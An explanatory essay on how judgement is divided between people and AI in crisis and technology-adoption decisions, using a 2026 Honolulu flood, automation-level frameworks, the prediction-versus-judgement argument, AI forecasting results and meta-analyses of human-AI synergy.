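# Dividing judgement between people and AI in crisis decisions and technology adoption

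## How a decision can be shared between people and AI

Human-machine teaming means that people and a machine share the work of one task or decision. The machine today is usually artificial intelligence (AI), software that learns patterns from data and uses them to forecast, classify, write or plan. Emergency services use it to forecast floods, armed forces use it to find possible targets, and firms use it to assess suppliers. In many of these uses the software is a decision-support system, which provides information or recommendations while a person formally decides. How much the person really decides varies widely, and this matters especially in crises and adoption decisions. In a crisis, someone must choose within hours or minutes on poor information. An adoption decision is the choice of whether, where and how fast to bring a technology into use, which takes longer and is often hard to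 undo.

### The steps of one decision

To decide whether to evacuate a town before a flood, someone has to gather information, such as the height of the stream, and use it to make a prediction. A prediction is an estimate of what is or will be the case and how likely it is. The next step is judgement, which means deciding what matters, how much each outcome is worth, and what to do given the prediction. People then have to act, by sending alerts and opening shelters, and later learn from the outcome. A person can do any of these steps and a machine can do at least part of each, and they often share a step.

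The flood that struck the North Shore of Oʻahu, the island where Honolulu lies, on the night of 19–20 March 2026 illustrates all five, mostly through their failures. WTOP News' *Flying blind* (2026) reconstructs the night hour by hour. A weather radar on the neighbouring island of Molokaʻi had been out of order since 12 March. A gauge in the Kaukonahua Stream recorded a rise of two feet in the two hours to 8:25 p.m., but the city had not yet opened its emergency operations centre and its emergency staff were off duty. According to WTOP News' *Honolulu Council Criticizes Slow City Response To North Shore Flooding* (2026), the city's emergency manager, Randal Collins, later told council members that the stream monitors do not alert anyone automatically, so the gauge had recorded the crucial fact without anyone knowing it. Meanwhile Wendell Toki, who lived beside the stream, was gathering information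 himself, noticing that his rain bucket was full and his chickens had gone silent.

The prediction was poor too. That afternoon the National Weather Service forecast about a quarter of an inch of rain, and the mayor said he heard a forecast of two to three inches that evening. He later put the actual rainfall at ten inches in two hours. The forecasters did acknowledge "atypically high uncertainty for such a short lead time". Elsewhere, Google already uses AI to predict river floods days in advance and has extended the work to flash floods in cities, as Mail & Guardian's *When the waters rise, can AI deliver reliable flood warnings?* (2026) describes.

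By 11:40 p.m. the stream had reached its flood level of 28 feet, and by midnight it stood above 30. A week earlier, officials had evacuated Otake Camp, a flood-prone settlement on its bank, when the stream was at 29 feet. This time they held off. Collins did not want people driving through flooded roads in the dark, and he and his colleagues were also watching a reservoir with a 120-year-old dam whose failure could have killed thousands. The city's managing director added that evacuees need somewhere to go, and that he expected others to call an early order premature. A better forecast would have helped with some of this, but it would not have settled how many needless evacuations are worth accepting for one timely one. Needless evacuations cause problems too. *New report lays out highs and lows of Honolulu tsunami response* (Harriman-Pote, 2026) describes how a tsunami threat in July 2025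 set off a mass evacuation of downtown Honolulu and jammed the roads.

People can also make a judgement in advance and set a rule. Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *North Shore Oʻahu homes flood as heavy rain falls on saturated ground* (2026) reports that, a weekend before the flood, the governor said a reservoir level above 83 feet was a concern and that at 85 feet "we tend to evacuate". A machine could apply that rule instantly, but the rule concerned the dam, and the water that flooded the homes came from elsewhere. Monitoring data showed the reservoir at 85 feet around 9 a.m., hours after residents had waded out of their homes.

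The evacuation order came at about 5:30 a.m. People and AI can also share the work of acting on a decision. Rob Dale, who runs emergency management in Ingham County, Michigan, told Grist for *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* that he would let a chatbot draft an alert but would want to control its sending. The software company Axonis (2026) advertises a more automated approach, a flood-warning system that customers can configure to set off sirens, warning lights and barriers automatically. The system has been live in Galveston County, Texas, since April, but the company's announcement gives no results from a real flood.

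The wording of a message partly determines the decision, whoever sends it. The reader is meant to respond differently to a seasonal outlook, a flood watch, a warning and an evacuation instruction. In a test across six African countries, published by Mail & Guardian, most of 36 chatbot answers gave sensible first advice to families in rising water, but some systems could not establish whether a warning was in force for the user's area.

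As for learning, the council questioned officials within two weeks, and by October the city was developing a system that would use monitors and machine learning to flag hazards (Harriman-Pote, 2026, *Honolulu emergency managers want AI to help spot floods earlier*). Engineers can train a forecasting model on that night's rainfall, but they can't give the model or the council a record of what an order at midnight would have done.

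### Fitts's list and its critics

Which steps should go to the machine? The classic answer comes from a 1951 report on air traffic control edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. It contains eleven statements, which de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint. People, on this list, surpassed the machines of the day at:

- detecting very small amounts of light or sound
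- perceiving patterns of light or sound
- improvising and using flexible procedures
- storing very large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant facts
- reasoning inductively
- exercising judgement

Machines surpassed people at:

- responding quickly and applying great force smoothly and precisely
- repetitive, routine tasks
- storing information briefly and then erasing it completely
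- reasoning deductively, including computation
- doing many different things at once

A designer who followed the list literally would automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. In the flood, the machine would do the arithmetic and the director would read the radar picture.

Half of the human column is now out of date, most obviously pattern perception and long-term storage. Fitts and his co-authors anticipated this and wrote that nobody could foresee what machines people would build. Later critics objected that the list has no place for tasks that both people and machines do well, or that neither does well. They also objected that it fixes the division once, although a director with an empty inbox and a director with forty calls waiting may need different help. Dekker and Woods (2002) went further in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better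 at, machines are better at"). They argued that nobody can give one task to a machine and leave the other tasks unchanged, because automation changes what people do and which skills they use. An officer who used to read stream gauges all night and now waits for an alarm has a different job, and will know less about the stream when the alarm is wrong. *The generative paradox* (2026) turns this into a design criterion by counting the abilities that people keep or lose among the results of a division of tasks.

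De Winter and Dodou partly defend the list. They treat it as a theory that explains what gets automated, since machines tend to take over the functions at which they outperform people, and they note that many of the more detailed replacements have been tested only in laboratories. This seems right as history, but it doesn't help much with the evacuation, where the question is what the director will still be able to do after part of the work is automated.

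### Levels of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, asked two things at once: which kind of work a machine does, and how far it goes. They divided the work into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing it. These correspond roughly to the first four steps above. A designer can automate each of them to a different degree, and for choosing and acting the authors used a ten-point scale:

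1. The computer offers no help.
2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it so decides.
10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

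A flood system might therefore collect gauge readings with no human help, produce a forecast that a meteorologist can correct, leave the choice to the director (level 4), and sound the sirens on the director's command. Calling the whole system "automated" or "human-controlled" would leave out most of these differences.

The scale describes a design, though, and people don't always behave as the design assumes. Jamieson and Skraaning, two human-factors researchers, agree with their colleague Kaber that such models may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that their predictions diverge from real-life observations. The scale's even numbering also hides a break, which Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, locate between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 nothing happens until a person approves the action, while at level 6 the action goes ahead unless someone stops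 it.

### In, on and out of the loop

The labels "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" recur throughout the debate. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before the system takes it. With a human on the loop, a person watches the system and can stop it. When people are out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can approve or stop the action in time.

The two arrangements are easiest to tell apart when the person is absent. Suppose software had read the Kaukonahua gauge at 8:25 p.m. and recommended evacuating Otake Camp. With a human in the loop, the recommendation would have waited until someone came on duty to approve it. With a human on the loop, the sirens would have sounded after the veto period, with nobody there to ask whether the roads were passable. Choosing between the arrangements therefore involves a view about whether it is worse to fail to evacuate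 or to evacuate without a human check.

Labels such as "in the loop" don't show how much influence a person has over a decision. A city might require its director to approve every evacuation order. In one case, the director sees the gauge readings and the forecast with its uncertainty, has an hour to decide, and can send a police car to check the road or redraw the evacuation zone. In another, the director gets a message at 3 a.m., the fortieth that night, with only a zone number and two buttons, and it expires in ninety seconds. Both directors are in the loop, but the second has too little information and time to judge the order. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to the label for this reason and propose asking who is involved, where they sit in the process, what they can see, when they can intervene, and whether intervening has any meaningful effect.

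The second director is realistic too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews reports of "approval fatigue", in which users of AI agents (systems that carry out many steps by themselves) stop paying attention to what they approve. Speed has a similar effect. When military software cuts the time from finding a target to striking it from hours to minutes or seconds, a final human decision may involve little real control, according to the Straits Times column *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. People who monitor a system also lose attention when nothing happens for long stretches. Mitchell and colleagues describe an "out-of-the-loop" problem of this sort, in which a person still formally supervises but has lost track of the situation.

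Baum and Laux conclude that a person who monitors an AI system with training, time and authority may protect people better than one who approves its decisions without scrutiny. Their argument is conceptual and does not show how often either case occurs, but it is enough to reject the assumption that having a person "in the loop" is safer by definition.

Some writers add a human over the loop, who sets the objectives and reviews results in bulk. The governor's reservoir threshold is a small example of setting terms in advance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends layering the three roles according to the stakes, with a person approving each of the most serious decisions individually, because someone who reviews only totals is slow to notice harm to a particular household.

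Who controls a decision is a separate question from how well the person and the AI perform together. Augmentation means that a person with AI does better than the person alone. Synergy is harder to reach because the person with AI must also do better than the AI alone. If the forecasting model is more accurate than the meteorologist, and the meteorologist using the model is more accurate than before but less accurate than the model, the city has augmentation without synergy. On forecasting accuracy alone, the city would do better to use the model's forecast unchanged.

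### Crisis decisions and adoption decisions

In March, Honolulu had to decide during a crisis whether to evacuate that night. By October, it was deciding whether and how to adopt machine learning for its flood watch.

| | Evacuating tonight | Adopting a flood-detection system |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes to hours | Months to years |
| Stakes | Lives and homes in one place | Public money, and the handling of every later flood |
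| Quality of data | Live but patchy, with little time to get more | Trials and other users' records, often from other places; time to collect more |
| Reversibility | Officials can call off an early order but cannot undo a late one | Possible on paper, harder once contracts, staff and skills have adapted |
| People involved | A few officials in one room | Managers, council, suppliers, staff, residents |

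*Designing AI Systems With Human-Machine Teams* (Saenz, Revilla and Simón, 2020) offers a coarser sorting from business research, based on more than twenty company case studies. It classes decisions by risk and openness, where a decision is open if nobody can list its relevant variables beforehand. When risk and openness are both low, the person acts as a foreman who steps in occasionally. When only risk is high, the person is a sentinel, ready for surprises, and when only openness is high, a coach who trains the system. When both are high, the person works as the machine's companion and keeps final authority. Evacuation and adoption both belong in that last class, so the scheme gives the person the same role in each. It does not account separately for time. A council can put off a purchase for a month and ask for a trial, whereas Collins had a little over three hours between the gauge's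 first sharp rise and the stream's overflowing.

The two decisions are also linked. At the hearing after the flood, Collins's remedy for unwatched gauges was more people. He had asked the council to fund eight posts on top of his department's fifteen. A detection system is another way to watch the gauges, and whoever specifies it also decides whether the duty officer gets a gate or a switch, what appears on the screen, and how many minutes the officer has to answer.

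## Why better predictions may make human judgement more valuable

If Honolulu's flood-detection system works, future duty officers will have better forecasts than Collins had in March, and their own judgement may matter more as a result. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) argues that the more armed forces rely on AI, the more important people become. The reasoning comes from economics, and much of it also applies to floods and to firms choosing software.

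### The argument step by step

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, had already set out the steps in a shorter essay:

1. Recent progress in AI is progress in prediction, in the statistical sense of filling in missing information from available data. Even recognising a tank in a photograph counts as prediction.
2. Prediction is only one part of a decision, which also needs data, judgement and action.
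3. When one good becomes cheaper, the goods that people use with it (its complements) become more valuable. Cheaper bread expands the market for butter.
4. Data and judgement therefore become more valuable as machines make prediction cheap.
5. In war the data are usually poor and the judgements hard and disputed, and machines cannot supply the judgement. Armed forces that use more AI will therefore depend more on people.

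Military history gives some support to the claim that human judgement complements machine prediction. Engines and long-range weapons automated much of the action in war, and sensors and networks later automated much of the data collection. Neither change eliminated the need for staff. Guided weapons let smaller forces do more, but headquarters grew because someone had to decide where each weapon should go. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect machine prediction to have a similar effect, and to spread hard decisions to junior soldiers whose equipment gives them a longer reach.

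The step about poor data depends heavily on there being an enemy. If one side becomes good at predicting where tanks will be, the other can hide them, feed the sensors false data or fight without tanks. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, revives a warning from David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from a panel advising the Reagan administration's missile-defence programme. Parnas objected that programmers would have to make assumptions about enemy weapons, which the enemy could change on the day of battle, and that nobody could test the system realistically before its first use. Machine learning has not removed that difficulty, because a model trained on last year's decoys may fail on this year's. This part of the argument is weaker for floods, which do not adapt to forecasts.

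### Good or poor data, clear or difficult judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay sort tasks into four cases, based on the supply of data and whether anyone can define the judgement clearly. They do not claim that people must stay involved in every decision.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear judgement** | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
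| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines should work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

A machine can take over a whole task when it has good data and a clear goal. Georgia Tech's account of the 2022 article cites the mining company Rio Tinto, whose self-driving trucks follow well-mapped routes and need little human help unless a road is closed or blocked.

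Automation is tempting but dangerous when the goal is clear and the data are poor. An automated weapon with precise instructions about what to attack may still fire on civilians because it has misidentified them. Clear instructions don't prevent this mistake, and they make it easier to act quickly on a false identification.

In intelligence work, surveillance usually produces more material than analysts can read. Software can sort it, but people have to decide what to look for and notice when a change of mission has made the old data irrelevant. Goldfarb and Lindsay use the phrase "human-machine teaming" only for this case. Strategy and command are harder still, because data are scarce and people disagree about the aim.

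Deciding whether to evacuate Otake Camp is more like command than trucking. So is deciding whether to adopt a flood-detection system, because few cities have comparable records and residents may want different things from the system. Smaller tasks within an evacuation belong elsewhere in the table; ordering camp beds for a shelter, for example, is logistics.

A task can also move from one category to another. Ten more years of gauge readings would improve the data, and a written rule can turn a difficult judgement into a clear one. According to Lindsay, full automation may be feasible when someone can specify "if X then Y" in advance and has plenty of data for recognising X. One judgement then governs many cases, which tends to move power to the top of an organisation. Where nobody can write the rule, power tends to spread to the people who see each case. Goldfarb and Lindsay compare this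 with medicine, where some diagnoses imply a standard treatment, but treatment for diabetes or depression varies so much between patients that a doctor still has to choose.

### What a forecast leaves undecided

A simple formula shows where prediction stops and judgement starts. An official should act when

p × L > C

where p is the chance of harm, L is the loss that acting would avoid, and C is the cost of acting. Dividing both sides by L gives a threshold: act when p is greater than C/L.

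Suppose evacuating a settlement costs $2 million, counting buses, shelters, lost wages and the risk of road accidents. One official puts the avoidable loss at $50 million, so the threshold for evacuating is a 4% chance of disaster. Another gives more weight to the lives of residents who can't leave without help and puts the loss at $200 million, which lowers the threshold to 1%. If the forecast is 3%, the first official should let people stay, because the expected avoidable loss of $1.5 million is less than the cost of evacuating, while the second should evacuate them, because the expected loss is $6 million.

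A better forecast cannot settle this disagreement. More rainfall data might change the 3% to 2% or 5%, but it would not show how much a life or a home should count. The two officials may partly disagree about facts, such as how many people are at home that night, and software could help with that. The rest of their disagreement is about values. Judging the harm done by acting also depends on values, because someone has to decide how bad it is to frighten people for nothing or to jam the roads, as the evacuation of downtown Honolulu did in 2025.

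The example so far supports Goldfarb and Lindsay, but a better forecast can also make a judgement matter less. Suppose the stream floods on thirty of a thousand such evenings. A crude forecast gives a 3% chance of flooding every evening, and the two officials disagree every time. A sharper forecast might give 50% on 56 evenings, 28 of which bring a flood, and about 0.2% on the other 944, two of which do. Both officials would then evacuate only on those 56 evenings, so their continuing disagreement about the value of L would no longer affect any decision.

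But when predictions are easier to make, people make more of them, and this creates more decisions. A city with one forecast for the whole shore makes one decision. With an hourly forecast for every street, it has to decide whether a 2% chance justifies waking a care home's residents, closing a school or clearing one row of houses, and many of these forecasts will fall between 1% and 4%. Whether judgement becomes more valuable overall therefore depends on how much sharper the forecasts get and how many new decisions they create, which the comparison with bread and butter leaves out.

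### When prediction and judgement need each other

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) provides the mathematics behind the claim that prediction and judgement are complements. In its basic model, a person chooses between a safe action with a known payoff and a risky one whose payoff depends on which of two states the world is in. The person knows neither the state nor the risky action's payoff in each state. Prediction reveals the state, while judgement, which takes time, reveals the payoffs.

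Some illustrative numbers make the result easier to see. Let the safe action pay 6, and let the risky one pay either 10 or 0, with equal chances in each state. The two states are also equally likely. If thinking takes no time, the average payoffs are:

| | No prediction | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|
| **No judgement** | 6 | 6 |
| **Judgement** | 7 | 8 |

Without judgement, the person takes the safe 6, because the gamble averages only 5. A perfect prediction of the state doesn't change this choice, because the person still doesn't know what the risky action would pay in that state. With judgement but no prediction, the person takes the risk only if it pays 10 in both states, which happens a quarter of the time and raises the average to 7. With both, the person takes the risk whenever it pays 10 in the state that has arisen, and the average rises to 8. The prediction therefore adds 1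 to the average, but only if the person also has judgement.

But thinking takes time, and in an emergency delay can do serious harm. In this example, if the delay destroys more than a quarter of the payoff, the 8 shrinks to less than 6, so the person should take the safe action at once and even a perfect forecast has no value. When thinking takes almost no time, making it even faster slightly reduces the value of prediction, because a person who can quickly work through both states has less need to know which one is coming. Prediction and judgement reinforce each other between these extremes. A better forecast may therefore be of little use to an officer with ninety seconds to respond, unless someone has already worked out what to do with it.

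Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb later narrowed this claim in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), which separates two skills. "Opportunity judgment" means noticing something worth starting or improving, such as realising that a stream gauge should set off an alarm. In their model, this skill always becomes more valuable as tools improve. "Payoff judgment", the kind used in the flood formula, means knowing which action suits a given situation, and it does not always become more valuable. A doctor with an AI diagnostic tool puts less effort into the diagnosis, and if effort falls far enough, the tool no longer makes the doctor's skill at choosing treatments more valuable.

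### How good machine forecasts became in 2026

Much of Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument depends on prediction becoming cheap and good, which has largely happened for questions about current affairs. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of its ten best-performing AI bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. In four tournaments between mid-2024 and mid-2025, the bots scored between −8.9 and −20.0. They scored −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26, a statistical tie, that summer (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

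Other comparisons show similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July, several AI systems' scores on this forecasting test were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records). The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate. In September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

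The best human forecasters still outperform the bots. Four of the ten professionals in the summer tournament beat every bot, though nine had done so in the spring. The bots' forecasts also vary in quality. When Metaculus pooled all 274 bots instead of the best ten, the score fell to −12.08. An organisation that buys forecasts still has to judge which forecasters to trust.

These contests also use questions that suit AI. A typical question is how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. The answer is clear within months, and there is plenty of news to read in the meantime. A flash flood two hours away and a surprise attack are different problems. Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, expects AI to improve short-term political forecasting but not to end strategic surprise, because the necessary data are often missing, classified or corrupted by an adversary.

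Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a post by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, suggests that the real challenge may now be using accurate forecasts rather than producing them, much as Goldfarb and Lindsay would expect. A single probability is little help to someone choosing among many options, who also needs to know why an event is likely and what would make it less so. The forecaster is optimistic that AI can supply those explanations too, which would leave people with less to do than Goldfarb and Lindsay suppose.

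### Whether judgement becomes cheap too

If better predictions make judgement more valuable, they also give people a reason to automate it. The argument that people become more important holds only if machines can't provide judgement. In 2019 Agrawal and colleagues assumed they can't, writing that working out payoffs "is not a prediction problem". Lindsay has been less certain, and after the 2022 article appeared he asked when judgement would be automated and whether some parts of it never could be.

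The assumption looks weaker now. A language model can list what is at stake in an evacuation, apply a stated set of priorities to every street and explain the result. It may also be able to infer a person's priorities from past behaviour. Suppose that when an evacuation would cost about $2 million, a director has ordered it whenever the forecast exceeded 2%, and not otherwise. Those choices imply an L of $100 million, which software could use to predict what the director would order tonight. Agrawal and colleagues foresaw that as people exercise judgement in more cases, they create a record that others can study and turn into a program. By 2025 they were describing generative AI as a tool that provides aspects of both kinds of judgement.

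Being able to predict what the director would decide does not give a machine the authority to decide it. The director acts for the residents and the council, who may have other views about L. Even if a machine predicted everyone's views correctly, someone would still have to decide whose view counts when they disagree. The record of past choices may also contain mistakes. For example, the director may have held off at 1.5% last year only because the newspapers had mocked the previous false alarm, and would be ashamed to see that choice become policy.

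Lindsay wrote in 2023 that AI is of little use for determining an organisation's mission and values. This is out of date as a description of what the software can produce, since a chatbot can draft a mission statement in seconds. But the draft commits nobody until people with the authority to do so adopt it, and they are the ones who can be held accountable for it. They also cannot assume that a model's actions will match the values in its written answers, which is one reason researchers test models in war games.

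Brenner argues in *Myth of the AI Oracle* that the more consequential a decision is, the less people will want machines alone to make it. People may well have this preference, but it does not show that a machine would choose worse. The case for human authority is stronger when it rests on who is entitled to set the values. That argument still leaves open how much of the work of applying those values people should do themselves.

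A council can also delegate evacuation decisions to a machine by instructing it to use an L of $100 million and order evacuations accordingly. The machine then has only the authority that the council gave it. The council's choice of L becomes more consequential, because the machine can apply that one figure to every later flood with little effort.

### The case for deciding beforehand

Human judgement on the night may not be very good, either. Goldfarb and Lindsay acknowledge that political psychologists have found many obstacles to clear judgement, and that choices about life and death are especially hard. A tired official who has just read complaints about the last false alarm may behave as if L in the formula were $50 million, and an hour later, after a call from a frightened resident, as if it were $200 million. The official would then give opposite orders, although the forecast was still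 3% and nothing in the town had changed. Neither order clearly reflects the official's real values.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues offer a better candidate, which is what people would choose if they applied their most considered judgement to all the information available at the time. They propose that algorithms act as "thought partners" to help people get closer to it. Such help could be useful in a crisis, when few people do their most considered thinking, but the proposal is about how to design these tools and is not evidence that they work in those conditions.

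A council could instead do that thinking in the dry season. It could hear from residents, argue about the two officials' figures and settle on $100 million, which gives a threshold of 2% when evacuation costs $2 million. Everyone would know the rule, and the council would treat similar nights alike. The rule would also address the delay in Agrawal and colleagues' model, because nobody would have to work out that night what a 3% forecast implies. A machine could apply the rule as soon as the forecast arrived.

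Agrawal and colleagues extend this argument to cases where nobody can predict which state the world is in. The best available choice may then be a default that does well on average, which is easy to program. The most complex tasks might therefore be easier to automate than moderately complex ones. People would handle the cases in the middle, which are too rare for anyone to have written a rule but predictable enough for careful thought to help. This is hard to reconcile with Goldfarb and Lindsay's view that people have the advantage when data are sparse and judgement is difficult. The programmed default seems reasonable for a bank that can tolerate refusing some honest card payments. It is much less attractive in a military crisis, where a default that does well on average could still lead to war.

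Rules can also fail when conditions differ from those they were written for. Hawaiʻi's reservoir threshold did not help the people whose homes the stream flooded. The cost of evacuating can change too. If it is dark and roads are already under water, evacuating might cost $6 million instead of $2 million once the risk of drownings is included. With L still at $100 million, the threshold rises to 6%, and an automatic order at 2% would send people into greater danger than they would face by staying.

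Under a more careful rule, the council would decide in advance how much a life saved counts against a needless evacuation, and software would recalculate p, L and C from the night's evidence. The duty officer would no longer have to decide what a life is worth during an emergency. But the officer would still have to notice events the council never considered, such as a blocked escape road that the software has no data on, and would need the authority to depart from the rule.

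## Whether people and AI together beat the better of the two alone

Across hundreds of experiments, people on average do better with AI than without it, but the pair does worse than whichever of the two is better alone. A duty officer who can overrule the flood software, and who cancels more good warnings than bad ones, may leave the city worse off than the software alone would have.

### Measuring the gain

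A full experiment of this kind produces three scores: the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together. Augmentation and synergy are differences between these scores:

augmentation = together − person alone

synergy = together − the better of person alone and AI alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) discusses two experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that had very different results. Participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews in one and classified photographs of birds in the other. The AI was equally accurate in both, and participants saw its prediction before giving their own answer.

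| | People alone | AI alone | Together | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

In the hotel review task, the AI helped people a lot, but a website would have caught more fakes by using the AI alone. In the bird task, people and AI together did better than either alone. When people are better than the AI, augmentation (the gain over people alone) equals synergy (the gain over the better of the two), so any improvement over people alone counts as synergy.

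Augmentation is easy to achieve with a good enough AI, because a person can accept its answer every time. Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, therefore ask why a person should be involved at all, ethical and legal reasons aside. Those reasons often apply to evacuations and weapons. Where the law forbids a machine from deciding alone, augmentation is the comparison that matters in practice, though the synergy figure still shows how much accuracy is lost under that rule.

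Percentage points work for one experiment, but other researchers measure minutes, dollars of error or marks out of ten. To put all of these on one scale, reviewers use Hedges' g:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the average scores of the two groups, s is the standard deviation (roughly, how far individual scores spread around the average), and J is a correction for small samples. Suppose people with AI average 69 points, people alone average 55, and the standard deviation is 20. The 14-point difference is 0.7 standard deviations. With twenty people in each group, J is 0.98, so g is about 0.69. Researchers conventionally treat 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. They reverse the sign for measures where lower is better, such as errors or minutes, so that a positive g always means the first group did better.

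g puts results on a common scale, but it doesn't measure their practical importance. A g of 0.5 could mean ten points on one test and two points on another, and the improvement could be in lives saved or in slightly better slogans.

### The 2024 review and the 2026 update

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into one average. Vaccaro and colleagues searched 5,126 papers from January 2020 to June 2023 for theirs and kept the 74 that had tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. Most of the AI tested was the older, predictive kind. In October 2026 the same three researchers published a second meta-analysis, restricted to generative AI (systems such as chatbots that produce text or images). In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents search for papers, read them and extract the numbers. The agents repeat this work on a schedule as new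 papers appear.

| | 2024 review | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Effect sizes (separate values of g) | 370 | 1,955, of which 171 for synergy |
| Average augmentation (95% interval) | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Average synergy (95% interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The two reviews share almost no studies and cover different technology, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence that the pattern is real. The evidence that synergy is getting worse is weaker, because the two intervals for synergy overlap and dropping eight outlying experiments from the update shrank the average from −0.35 to −0.20. There is no reason to expect better AI to produce synergy by itself, since a better model may raise the joint score but also raises the score that the pair has to beat.

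The update's synergy figure is based on much less evidence than its augmentation figure, because fewer than one in ten of the effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. These experiments may differ from the rest in other ways.

#### What went with gains and losses

In the 2024 review, the most important factor was who was stronger alone. Average synergy was +0.46 when people were stronger and −0.54 when the AI was stronger. The loss would be expected if people waver between their own answer and the AI's, so that the pair performs better than one member but worse than the other. Wavering can't explain the gain, which requires the pair to outperform its stronger member. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's advice, and the authors suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the advice is wrong. This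 is a hypothesis, since their data show only a correlation between people being stronger alone and the pair's gain.

In the update, people gained a lot from using generative AI when it was stronger than they were, but not when they were stronger. A gain in the second case would mean that the two together beat the better of the two alone, which is synergy, so the most encouraging result of 2024 has not clearly carried over to chatbots.

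The kind of task also mattered. Decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options, showed losses in 2024 (−0.27). Creation tasks, in which people produce open-ended work such as a text or an image, showed a gain (+0.19). That gain came from only 34 effect sizes and could be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. In the update, AI outperformed people mainly on decision tasks, and the two performed about equally on creation tasks. Drafting a flood alert may therefore be a better job to share with AI than deciding whether to send it, if accuracy is all that matters.

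In the update, dividing the work was associated with better results for both augmentation and synergy. One way to divide it is to give the person and the AI different subtasks instead of having both answer the same question. The 2024 review had little data on this, because only three of its experiments had assigned separate subtasks in advance. Their average synergy was +0.22, but this estimate was far too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Explanations of how the AI reached its answer made no significant difference in the 2024 review, but were associated with larger augmentation in the update. Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, gained less from AI than other participants did.

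#### How far to trust the averages

Both reviews found very high heterogeneity, meaning the true effect differs a great deal from one experiment to another. The usual measure, I², is the share of the variation between results that sampling chance does not explain, and in the update it was about 93% for augmentation and 94% for synergy. The interval around −0.35 covers only the uncertainty about the average, and the range that a new team might fall into is much wider and includes clear gains.

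The findings about task type, division of labour and explanations are also only associations. Experiments that divided the work may have used better AI or easier tasks. The authors also tested each factor separately, without correcting for the number of comparisons. They call these analyses exploratory and ask for experiments that vary one factor at a time.

The agents screened 15,495 records, passed 2,403 to the next stage and included 420 papers. Because automation could have introduced errors, the authors reviewed samples of 30 papers at each stage themselves and had a model from a different company audit the work. The model agreed with 90% of the decisions on titles and abstracts and 83% of those on full papers. It found no wrong average, standard deviation or sample size in the 30 papers whose numbers it checked. That is reassuring, but 30 papers without errors are still compatible with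 an error in as many as one paper in ten, and two AI systems may misread the same sentence in the same way.

Selective publication is a smaller worry for synergy than for augmentation. In the update, small experiments reported larger augmentation than big ones, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The synergy results showed no significant sign of this pattern. Successful results are presumably also easier to publish, so any such bias should have made the synergy average too high.

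### Why the errors have to differ

If the average pair does worse than its better member, the weaker member may have nothing to add, or the pair may be failing to use what that member could add. The fake-review experiment suggests the second, assuming the people's mistakes and the AI's were unrelated.

A review is either fake or genuine, so whenever the person and the AI disagree, one of them is right. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on about 40% of the reviews (0.55 × 0.73), both would be wrong on about 12%, and they would disagree on the remaining 48%. If the person always chose the right answer when they disagreed, the pair would score 88%, compared with 73% for the AI alone. But the AI would be right in about seven out of ten disagreements, so the person would have to settle more than seven in ten correctly to improve on it. The pair's actual score corresponds to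 about six in ten, which is better than chance but worse than always accepting the AI's answer.

At the other extreme, suppose the AI is wrong on a quarter of the cases and the person is wrong on all of those and some others. Even a perfect referee choosing between their answers would then be right on at most 75% of cases, the same as the AI alone. The possible gain from combining them depends on how much their errors differ.

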